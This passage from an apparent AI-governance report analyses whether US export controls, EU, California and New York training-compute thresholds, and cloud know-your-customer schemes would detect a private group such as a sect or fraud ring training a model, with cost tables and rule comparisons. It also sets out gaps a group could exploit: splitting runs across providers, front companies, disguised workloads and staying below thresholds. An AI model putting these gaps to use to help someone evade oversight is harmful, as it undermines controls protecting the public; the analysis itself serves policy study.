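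A Chinese company can therefore still rent up to 757 H100s from a foreign data centre without the provider needing a licence under section 744.24. That is plenty for training a small specialised model or running a finished one, but too few to compete with leading developers, who each have access to more than a million H100-equivalents. In Toner's terms, the limit makes sense for a frontier target, but it does little to stop a company from gaining a fixed capability that a smaller training run can already reach.

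### Private groups and the headquarters test

These figures apply only to customers from restricted places. Suppose a Japanese sect with Aum's reported billion dollars wanted 3,250 H100s so that it could do 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Because Japan is not on the list, an American supplier could ship the chips to the sect's trading company without a licence, or a data centre in Osaka could rent the sect the same computing power. The ownership checks would not stop the sect, because it has no Chinese parent to disclose, and section 744.24 does not require anyone to ask what the model is for. Some data centres may ask anyway. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to obtain statements about how customers will use the computing power, including for training models, but the purpose of this advice is to detect work for restricted companies.

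The Prince Group's home country, Cambodia, was under a US arms embargo when prosecutors charged the group's chairman in October 2025, so the headquarters test covered the group anywhere in the world. The State Department lifted the embargo that November, for reasons unrelated to chips or fraud. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026) then removed Cambodia from the D:5 list from 3 February 2026. (Katten's list of restricted countries still includes it.) By the time section 744.24 took effect, a Cambodian company could rent any amount of computing power in Europe without triggering the rule.

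Chips delivered to Cambodia still need a licence because the country remains in another restricted group, D:1. Controls on goods for military use there also continue, according to Mondaq's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues Final Rule Removing Cambodia* (2026). These controls would hinder a Cambodian scam business that wanted its own data centre in Cambodia, but not one that rented computing power abroad.

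The table sets out how the main rules apply to customers of different kinds.

| Customer | Chips delivered to it | More than 12 million TPP rented in a foreign data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Company in Shanghai | Licence: case by case up to about H200 level, otherwise refusal likely | Licence |
| Its subsidiary in Frankfurt | Licence: refusal likely | Licence |
| Private group in Japan | No licence | No licence |
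| Private group in Thailand | Licence since November 2026 | No licence |
| Private group in Cambodia | Licence | No licence since February 2026 |

The headquarters test does cover some private groups by accident. Governments often impose arms embargoes on countries at war, and the D:5 list includes Somalia, Yemen, Libya, Sudan and Burma, where armed groups operate. If such a group controlled a front company in Dubai from Yemen, the company would fall under the rule, because the ownership checks cover indirect control. The seller or the data centre would still have to discover that the group controlled it. A Yemeni militia is much less likely than a Japanese sect or a Southeast Asian fraud business to have the engineers and the money for a large training run, so the test is weakest for the private groups best able to train a model.

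Another gap in the rule applies to everyone. Section 744.24 does not cover computing time rented in an American data centre, because the chips there have not left the country, as the National Law Review's lawyers point out. It also does not restrict an American group that buys chips at home. A separate proposal in 2024 covered checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies.

### Controls on terrorists and weapons makers

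Other sections of the export regulations do apply to private groups, either because the government has listed them or because of what they plan to do.

Section 744.8 requires a licence to send anything the regulations cover, from AI chips to ordinary laptops, to people and organisations that the Treasury has placed under certain sanctions, including those against terrorists, weapons proliferators, drug traffickers and transnational criminal organisations. The Treasury sanctioned the Prince Group as a transnational criminal organisation in October 2025, so a seller needs a licence to supply the group with chips wherever it is based. The change in Cambodia's status did not affect this requirement.

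A list can only contain groups that officials already know about. The State Department included Aum in its first list of foreign terrorist organisations in October 1997, two and a half years after the subway attack. The Prince Group had allegedly run its fraud for nearly a decade before the Treasury acted. A listed group can also set up new companies that sellers may have no reason to connect to it.

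Sections 744.2 to 744.4 require a licence for any item, whether or not it is on a control list, if the sender knows that someone will use it for certain work on nuclear weapons, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons. The control on chemical and biological weapons applies in every country and to every kind of user, including private sects as well as armies. A supplier that knew a group was buying 50 H100s to design a nerve agent would need a licence even to deliver them to Tokyo. These sections set no minimum TPP, so in principle they cover even the small purchases that Sastry and colleagues would leave unregulated.

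In practice, the controls depend on the seller's knowledge. BIS tells exporters not to ignore warning signs, such as a customer's reluctance to say what a product is for, and not to avoid learning inconvenient facts. Without such signs, exporters have no general duty to investigate what a customer tells them. Front companies like those Aum used to buy its chemicals might show none of these signs when they order chips.

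The November 2026 rule shows that the government can shift this burden. A seller who gets no answer about Chinese ownership must now assume that the customer is Chinese-owned, but can usually ship chips to a Japanese customer without knowing what they are for. Extending the duty to purposes would be harder, because a seller can check ownership documents, while a criminal group would lie about its plans. BIS can also tell an individual seller that an order needs a licence because of a weapons risk, which makes up for what the seller doesn't know only if investigators already have a suspect.

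### How far the controls hold back companies

The controls have clearly affected Chinese AI developers, who need computing power on a scale that is hard to obtain discreetly. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, Tang and Tran (2026) argue that the H200 sales allowed in January would help Chinese firms make up a shortage of computing power for training frontier models. Before then, the best Nvidia chip that China could legally buy was the H20, and analysts estimate that the H200 is about six times as powerful. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the new policy would let Chinese buyers acquire just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that analysts expected China's own factories to make in 2026.

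If those estimates are right, the previous policy withheld more computing power than China could readily replace. The growth of data centres in Southeast Asia also suggests this. Chinese firms that could easily buy the best chips would have less reason to rent from foreign data centres, whose access to American hardware the US government can restrict.

But the same data centres also show how much the controls missed. Tang and Tran describe renting as a "path of least resistance" for restricted buyers, and mention reports that some used intermediaries to hide their identities. Others smuggled chips. Tang and Tran expect that stricter cloud rules could push Chinese firms back towards buying hardware, legally or illegally, while easier sales of H200s would reduce their need to rent.

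Chinese policy also contributes to the shortage. Beijing has reportedly told some firms to avoid foreign chips unless strictly necessary, and has tied some import approvals to purchases of Chinese chips. Tang and Tran see little sign that selling H200s is weakening China's push to build its own chips. On this evidence, the controls have slowed Chinese developers and raised their costs but have not stopped them. It is too early to say how much further the November rule will constrain them, because existing data centres have until February to obtain licences and BIS has not published the criteria it will use.

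Tang and Tran also discuss a weakness of any rule that depends on a limit. A customer can divide a large job among many rentals, each too small to attract attention. The provision on linked data centres deals with this where one system joins the sites, but it is harder to apply when the rentals come from separate providers that know nothing of each other. Members of a working group that the institute convened thought a limit might have to be ten times lower to catch a job split among about ten clusters.

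For the November rule, that would be 1.2 million TPP, or 76 H100s. To enforce such a limit, cloud companies would probably have to compare payment details and patterns of use across accounts. Tang and Tran think this would mainly burden researchers, start-ups and other lawful users. Even under this limit, 76 H100s could do 10^23 FLOP in about 39 days, and a private group from an unrestricted country would face no limit.

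## Training-compute thresholds in EU, California and New York law

A training-compute threshold puts legal duties on the developer of any model trained with more than a set number of FLOP. Unlike the headquarters test in US export controls, it applies regardless of the developer's nationality, so in principle it covers a Japanese sect as well as a company in Shanghai. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. At $5.60 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $39 million and one of 10^26 about $390 million, so a group with Aum's reported billion dollars could pay for either.

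### What the EU requires

The AI Act's rules on "general-purpose" models, which can do many different kinds of task, start to apply well below 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can produce text or speech, or make images or video from a text prompt. The developer of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

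If a model is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the EU AI Act presumes that it matches or exceeds the abilities of the most advanced models, and classes it as a model with "systemic risk". The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft. Developers who release models under a free and open licence are excused from some of the paperwork, but only below this threshold.

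The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Since developers reserve computing power in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total to within 30% before the main training run begins. The total covers all compute that adds to the model's abilities, including compute for generating private training data. It excludes failed experiments and, if the model was trained on a stronger model's outputs (distillation), the compute used to train the stronger model. A distilled model can therefore fall below the threshold even though much of its ability comes from a model above it.

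A developer can argue that a model above the threshold is not among the most advanced, but must provide the evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Just before that date, an amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the Act's separate duties for "high-risk" AI systems. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the powers over general-purpose models still took effect on schedule. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models and restrict their sale, wherever the developer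 has its headquarters.

The EU used these powers within a month. By 1 September it had sent information requests about model safety and copyright to more than thirty companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms. The EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, revealed the requests in an interview in which she also warned that very capable models could fall into terrorists' hands, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Act deals with that danger mainly by requiring developers to guard their models. A group that can't get hold of an existing model would have to spend $39 million or more on training, so this protection may be a bigger obstacle than any duty the Act places on the group itself.

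### When changing a model makes someone its provider

The Act places these duties on a model's "provider", the person or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider. The European Commission's rule of thumb is that they do if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

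If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP ($13 million of computing time) for a model with systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP ($130,000) for other general-purpose models. The team that removed the safety training from a Meta model for $200 would have been far below either figure.

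The Commission chose a proportion because training a larger model on the same extra data takes more compute. As a result, someone who used 3 × 10^25 FLOP to alter a model trained with 10^26 would not become its provider, but someone who trained a new model with 1.5 × 10^25 would have to notify the Commission. The Commission accepts that few modifications meet the test today. It designed the rule for a future in which people use much more compute to modify models. It also wanted to spare ordinary businesses that adapt a model for their own use, but the same exemption covers a criminal group that adapts one for an attack.

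### California and New York

California's SB 53 (text in the AGORA archive, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It covers any "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning by the same developer counts towards the total.

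Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, and must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. It must not retaliate against employees who work on the risk of such incidents for reporting dangers to the authorities. Heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks that covers, among other things, the security of unreleased models. They must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use only internally.

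The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident in which the model does one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon. Aum's attack on the Tokyo subway killed thirteen people. If a frontier model gave that kind of help with a similar attack, whether the attack qualified would depend on how many of the injured counted as seriously hurt.

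According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill's supporters narrowed it to meet opponents' concerns by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million, dropping independent audits and excluding models below the compute threshold. The final text includes a finding that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

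New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original version identified large developers by their compute, but the rewrite adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*.

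The two states' duties are now nearly the same. New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to run the law. Large developers must register with that office and, if they are privately owned, name everyone who holds 5% or more of the company. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* limits the law to models developed, released or operated at least partly in New York.

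A federal law could still override both state laws. President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI shortly before Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself; that would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. The administration was still pressing for federal legislation in the summer of 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). A clause in SB 53 provides that the law gives way to any federal law that overrides it.

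### The lapsed federal order

The 10^26 figure in both state laws first appeared in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump later revoked. The order required companies to report training runs above that threshold to the federal government, along with the results of safety tests and how they were protecting the model. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as virus genomes, the threshold was 10^23.

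The figure was lower because specialised biological models, such as AlphaFold 2, need much less compute to train than general ones. A model can become good at designing proteins or genomes by training only on that kind of data, so a threshold of 10^26 would have missed the models most relevant to altering a pathogen. The EU, California and New York have no comparable rule. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as modelling physical systems, is not a general-purpose model even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train. A model that only designed proteins would be exempt for the same reason.

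The order also required anyone who owned a very large computing cluster, including individuals, to report its location and computing power. This came closer to registering hardware than any of the three current laws. But the minimum size, which Ansari gives as 10^20 operations a second, was equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, some thirty times as many as a group would need to do 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

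### How many models and developers are above the thresholds

Bertuzzi (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, April 2026) wrote that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold in the following months. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026), a second-hand account, reports that Epoch AI's count was more than 30 in May. The true number is probably higher, because outsiders can count only the models whose training compute they can estimate, and the leading developers now publish little about their methods. The number of developers is smaller, since the leading ones have each trained several such models.

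Estimates for the 10^26 threshold are worse. *What is California's AI safety law*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also describes the threshold as several orders of magnitude above current training runs, which would mean the law covers nobody. That can't be right, because GPT-4 is thought to have needed about a fifth of 10^26 in 2023. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough to complete a 10^26 run in under two days if it could use all of them at once. Five to eight is therefore a plausible count of large developers, but there seems to be no reliable count of models above the threshold.

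### A private group that trains in secret

The three laws differ in whether they would cover a private group that trained a large model in secret and never released it.

| Law | Does its wording cover the group? | How would the regulator find out? | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably not | The developer's own notification, a complaint or an expert warning | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
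| SB 53 | Yes, above 10^26 FLOP | The developer's own reports, an employee or a member of the public | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| RAISE Act | Yes, above 10^26 FLOP, if partly in New York | As in California, plus registration of large developers | $1 million, then $3 million, for large developers only |

The EU's rules depend on a model reaching the market. The Act defines this as supplying the model "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge, so a sect that kept its model to itself would not be a provider. The European Commission's guidelines also treat some internal uses as reaching the market, including those that affect the rights of people in the EU. A fraud ring that used its own model on European victims might therefore be a provider, but the guidelines are not binding and the Act's own definition is narrower. It would be harder still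 to apply the rules to a group designing a weapon in private.

The American laws cover training itself. New York's definition of a "person" includes a syndicate, an association or any "group of persons acting in concert", which fits a sect or a crime syndicate. However, the group would have to spend about $390 million before either law covered it, and most of the duties would still not apply. Developers have to report on a new model only when they make it available to others. A group with revenue below $500 million would mainly have to report its own safety incidents. For example, if a sect killed more than 50 people with expert help from its model, it would have 15 days to inform California's Office of Emergency Services.

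If the allegations against the Prince Group are true, it would pass $500 million in revenue in 17 days, at $30 million a day, and would be a large developer under both laws. It would then have to publish on its website how it plans to manage catastrophic risks.

None of the three laws requires a chip seller, power company or cloud provider to report a training run, so in practice an outsider would have to notice something and report it. California's whistleblower protection could help if a group hid behind an ordinary company and hired engineers who didn't know its purpose. It would help much less inside a closed sect like Aum Shinrikyo, which murdered a member who wanted to leave.

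The fines are also small for such groups. A $1 million penalty would equal about 48 minutes of the Prince Group's alleged peak income. The EU's fine of 3% of turnover would be more serious, at 11 days' income, but a criminal group doesn't publish the accounts needed to calculate it. New York's fine for failing to register is $1,000 a day. None of the laws makes an unreported training run a crime, so police who discovered one would need other grounds to step in, much as the Japanese police did when Aum was making sarin. Prosecutors already have stronger tools against a group they can identify, such as the $15 billion forfeiture claim against the Prince Group's alleged bitcoin.

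### Arguments for and against thresholds

The main argument for thresholds is that they are easy to apply. A developer can work out its training compute before training starts, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for ability, but prefers it because one number reflects both the size of the model and the amount of training data. In the Cambridge master's thesis *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) adds that so few organisations can afford the largest runs that a regulator can concentrate on them and leave everyone else alone. Those runs are also the most likely to produce abilities that no earlier model had, so scrutinising them gives governments some warning of what cheaper models may do later.

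Kembery nevertheless argues that thresholds will fail as small models improve. He cites an estimate that the efficiency of training language models doubles every 8.4 months on average. If that rate had held since GPT-4's release in March 2023, matching GPT-4's performance would now take about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or just under $2 million of computing time. Even with a doubling every 13 months, the slow end of the estimate, it would take about a fifth of the EU threshold. A group that wanted a fixed capability could therefore get under the threshold by waiting, though Kembery warns that progress could stall, and an average trend is weak evidence about any particular dangerous ability.

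Supporters can reply that a threshold doesn't have to be the only test, since the EU can also designate models below 10^25 FLOP, which California and New York can't do. But that power helps only if officials already know about the model and its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The European Commission states that this standard will rise as the best models improve. In Toner's terms, the EU has written a frontier target into law. A model that could help a novice make a weapon might qualify one year but not the next, even though it would be just as dangerous.

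A lower threshold would cover more models but burden many more lawful developers. One proposal for an international agreement would set a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU figure. Executive Order 14110 offered a way to avoid this trade-off by setting a low threshold only for models trained on especially sensitive data, which would affect few ordinary businesses. That threshold would not have covered a general model that a group had adapted for the same purpose as those models.

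Most of the pressure in Europe is for a higher threshold. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically, because the largest training runs have been doubling in size about every six months. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among the Commission's plans for the year, but in April Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to a change. A higher threshold makes sense if the aim is to watch the leading companies. It would also reduce the work of enforcement, which has already been criticized for its pace and resources, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). But it would let a private group use ten times as much compute to train a model before the Act presumed that the model carried systemic risk.

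SB 53 at least requires California's Department of Technology to consider whether someone other than the developer could verify that a model is above the threshold. The department must do this when it decides whether to recommend changes to the law's definitions, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

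## Identity checks on cloud customers

The EU, California and New York laws rely on developers to report their own training runs. A cloud company that rents out chips knows how much compute its customers use without relying on their reports, because it bills them for it. A private group would also most likely turn to a cloud company, since renting spares it from finding a building, a power supply and scarce hardware, and it can stop paying once the model is finished. A know-your-customer (KYC) duty on cloud companies could therefore reach groups that export controls and training-compute thresholds miss. The United States has been working on such a duty since 2021 but has not finished it.

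### An order about hackers

The effort began as a response to hacking rather than AI. On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984. According to the law firm Steptoe, the order required the Commerce Department to make American providers of "infrastructure as a service" identify their foreign customers and keep records on them. These providers rent out servers on which customers can run whatever software they like. The order also allowed "special measures", or restrictions, against foreign people and places that used these services for cyberattacks.

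*Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) traces the order to the SolarWinds breach, which came to light in 2020. Hackers linked to Russia had entered American and allied government networks, partly by hijacking Microsoft's cloud services. The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry* describes a more routine problem, in which Chinese and Russian hackers rent American servers so that their attacks come from an American address. The National Security Agency is not allowed to monitor American networks, so the hackers are harder to spot there.

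The order gave the Commerce Department 180 days to write the rules, according to SC Media's *Last-minute Trump order adds new security regulation to cloud providers*. Cloud companies resisted and the work stalled. It resumed after President Biden's AI order of October 2023, which added the second purpose of finding out when foreigners used American cloud services to train very large models. In January 2024 the department published a proposed rule that covered both orders.

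### What the 2024 proposal would have required

The proposal would have required every American provider, and foreign companies that resell American cloud services, to run a customer identification programme similar to a bank's, according to the law firm Blank Rome. Providers would have collected each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, telephone number and internet addresses, and worked out who really owned the account. The proposal set no minimum purchase for these checks. Slack, Duffy and colleagues noted in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the proposal's definition of a cloud product was broad enough to include services that merely relay web traffic or look up website addresses.

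Providers would also have had to report any transaction they knew could lead to a foreign person training a large AI model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* notes that deliberately ignoring the signs would have counted as knowing. The Commerce Secretary would have decided which models were large enough, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, and Biden's order had set an initial threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Each report would have included the expected compute, start and end dates, and the customer's security practices, including any past breaches that could have exposed the model's weights.

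The department could then have used the special measures to make a provider close or refuse to open accounts, either for a single foreign customer or for everyone in a particular country.

Unlike the export controls, the proposal applied to foreign customers from every country. A Japanese sect that rented 50 chips from an American provider would have had to identify itself, but an American sect would not, because neither order covered domestic customers. The power to close accounts depended on evidence of malicious cyber activity, so officials could not have used it against a foreign customer merely because it was training a model that might later be dangerous.

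### Where the law stands in late 2026

Allison and Triolo expected final rules by the end of 2024, but none seem to have followed. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the proposal as not enacted. When President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, he also removed its instruction to require reports on large training runs.

President Trump's 2021 order on identity checks for cloud customers remains in force. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), a notice issued in March, extended by a year the state of emergency on which the order rests. The Commerce Department could therefore still finish the rule requiring the checks without a new law, more than five years after its original deadline. Until it does, American cloud companies have no duty under the rule to establish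 who their foreign customers are, though they must still avoid doing business with people and companies under US sanctions.

Congress is considering a different measure, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the export-control agency BIS license remote use of controlled chips and punish violations. BIS supported the bill. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), and senators from both parties sponsor a matching bill. Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access* reported on 17 November that the Senate had not passed the legislation. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

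Mint also reported that Nvidia had warned customers about the bill and indicated it would not sell chips to anyone who rents out more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. Both the bill and Nvidia's policy are aimed at China. The bill would affect a private group in Japan only if BIS used its new power to write a rule covering such groups.

### Checks that start at a set amount of compute

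Egan and Heim (2023) proposed a narrower design in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. A provider would investigate only customers who bought more than a set total of FLOP. They suggested starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly, and might lower it as training became more efficient or raise it if society got better at coping with powerful models.

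A provider cannot always tell in advance how much compute a customer will use, so it would keep a running total and set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expected few customers to be near the threshold, because most use far less compute than a leading AI developer. Orders worth tens of millions of dollars also usually involve negotiations with a sales team, so the provider already knows about them.

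The checks come from banking. The customer would supply its registration documents and the names of its directors and beneficial owners, meaning anyone who holds at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it. The provider would compare these details with official registers, ask in general terms what the compute was for, and watch for use that did not match the answer. It would report to the government any customer that fitted a "high-risk" profile.

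Most of the suggested warning signs, such as directors tied to a country of concern or large flows of data to it, concern foreign governments. Two could also apply to private groups. The first is a request for much more compute than the best current models need, which a group with modest aims would rarely make. The second is money from an unclear source, which is the sign most likely to expose a criminal enterprise. Such an enterprise could lose access if it could not explain its funds, but a conglomerate like the Prince Group could attribute the money to its lawful businesses.

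Egan and Heim's history of banks' customer checks shows that the rules achieve little without enforcement. American banks had to report large cash transactions from 1972, but few complied until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Reporting then rose sharply, but so did evasion, as customers began splitting deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. Congress later made this practice, known as structuring, a crime. Strict rules also don't catch everyone, since banks in most of the world were subject to know-your-customer rules throughout the Prince Group's alleged fraud.

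The great advantage of acting through the cloud is that a provider can withdraw its service at any time, whereas officials can't recall a chip that has already left the country.

### What a provider can learn from a bill

A cloud company promises not to look at its customers' code or data, so any scheme has to rely on what the company already sees. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines how much that information reveals. Billing records show which chips a customer rented, how many, and for how long, and a customer can hardly falsify them.

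A bill for 1,000 H100s for 30 days covers 720,000 chip-hours. At top speed, those chips could do at most 2.6 × 10^24 operations in that time. At a more realistic utilisation of 40%, the total is about 10^24. Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimate "compute accounting". It gives an upper limit for any single training run, because the customer may have trained several small models instead, or spent the month running a finished one.

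The number of chips a customer rents can suggest a large training run. Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach 10^26 FLOP. Those figures give about 1.6 × 10^26, so about 38,000 chips would be enough, but few customers rent close to either number. Heim and colleagues also want providers to record how fast customers use compute, because someone could start training a model with one provider and finish with another. Each provider would see only a modest amount of compute used, but could still notice that the cluster was unusually large.

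Other technical records could help show what the chips were doing. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate, with heavy traffic between them and little to the outside world, while a chatbot constantly exchanges messages with its users. Six providers told Heim and colleagues that they often already collect such data to improve their service. In tests on a public collection of over 3,000 computing jobs, researchers trained software to distinguish ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy.

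Heim and colleagues doubt that real cloud services would match the researchers' 95% accuracy, because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few standard set-ups. Even 95% might not be good enough. If a provider wrongly reported one in twenty of its 1,000 large, lawful customers, it would send the government fifty false alarms. A customer could also disguise a training run by computing less efficiently, which would be expensive for a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars but more affordable for a small one.

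None of these records show what the model is learning. A provider could see that a customer had used 10^23 FLOP but not that it had trained on virus genomes, so it could not have enforced the lower threshold for biological models in Biden's order. Some new chips have a sealed area that can prove certain facts about a job while keeping the rest secret, and in principle a customer could use it to show which data it had trained on. Heim and colleagues say developers have yet to show that this works in commercial use. Egan and Heim say some providers already sell sealed computing so that they can't see what customers do.

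Billing data is good evidence of how much compute a customer used but poor evidence of who the customer is, because names, card details and internet addresses are much easier to fake than chip-hours.

### What $50 million buys

Suppose a group has $50 million, wants to train a general-purpose model, and has no owner or office in a country under a US arms embargo. Rental prices vary with the contract and the chip shortage, so the table uses both the $5.60 an hour applied so far and half that price, with an assumed utilisation of 40%.

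| Training run | Chip-hours (H100) | Cost at $5.60 | Cost at $2.80 | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.7 million | $3.9 million | $2 million | 325 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 million | $39 million | $20 million | 3,250 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 70 million | $393 million | $196 million | 32,500 |

At the higher price, $50 million buys about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than half of what GPT-4 is thought to have needed. The group could not reach 10^26 FLOP unless the price fell to about 71 cents an hour.

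The group would also be unwise to spend its whole budget on one run. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model takes two to four times as much compute as the final training run, because developers have to experiment first. The group could then afford a final run of between 3 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP at $5.60 an hour, or about twice that at $2.80. A careful group would therefore probably stay below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP even without trying to.

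The next table shows what each rule would reveal about a run slightly above each level. The last two rows are proposals that no government has adopted.

| Rule | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| US remote-access rule | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | Basic paperwork, if the group puts the model on the market | Group must notify the Commission, if it puts the model on the market | Same as for 10^25 |
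| California's SB 53 | Nothing | Nothing | Group must report on itself |
| US proposal of 2024 | Identity of a foreign customer | Identity of a foreign customer | Identity and a report on the run |
| Egan and Heim's scheme | Nothing | A warning to the provider | Full checks and possibly a report |

No rule in force would require anyone except the group itself to report any of these runs. The ownership checks in BIS's remote-access rule cover only links to restricted places, and the rule applies to companies from 22 countries, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). The rule would not apply to the smallest run even if the group were Chinese, because 325 H100s are less than half its threshold.

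The two proposals would have done only slightly better. The Commerce Department's version would have given an American provider the group's name, or at least the name it used, but required no report on a training run below 10^26 FLOP, nearly eight times what the group could buy. Egan and Heim's scheme sets its threshold at GPT-4's level, roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Spending the full $50 million at $5.60 an hour would buy the group 64% of that. The provider would get its first warning but not its second, and would not have to investigate.

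Egan and Heim's threshold could fall over time, though. If it had fallen in line with the efficiency gains Kembery cites, it would now be about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, low enough to cover every run in the table and any start-up that spent $2 million on computing.

The group would also have to persuade a provider to rent it thousands of scarce chips. The sales team would want to know that it could pay, and might prefer a customer with long-term plans. But because this check is about money, a group that paid in advance would probably pass.

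### Splitting, front companies and stolen accounts

Even with a low threshold, a customer could avoid identity checks by splitting its work among several providers, much as bank customers have split transactions. Heim and colleagues think this "structuring" of compute would be hard for the largest models. Each new generation tends to need about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold is set just above what current models need, a developer would have to split the next one among more than ten providers, and few companies can supply large enough clusters.

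That argument holds for an ambitious developer facing a high threshold. It is much weaker for a group with $50 million, which could stay below a high threshold without splitting its work. Under a threshold of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, the group would need only three providers for a run of 10^24 FLOP, and many more companies can rent out a hundred chips than ten thousand. Splitting a run between distant sites slows it down, though by less than it used to.

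Cloud providers could compare records to find customers they have in common. American competition law may restrict this because the providers are rivals, and Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on what is allowed. They note that officials have already said companies may share information about cyber threats. Cryptographic methods would let two providers identify their shared customers without showing each other the rest of their lists.

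A shared list is useful only if the same customer appears on it twice, and a group could avoid that by renting through several front companies. Connecting them requires finding out who owns each one. In 2023 Egan and Heim hoped that a new American register of company owners would make this easier, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. Heim and colleagues add that AI is making false identity documents more convincing. For the largest orders, they suggest that providers adopt the "enhanced due diligence" used by banks, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a customer and its owners. That would be a serious obstacle for a company that exists only on paper, but less of one for a group with a real business, such as the Prince Group or Aum Shinrikyo, which had a hospital.

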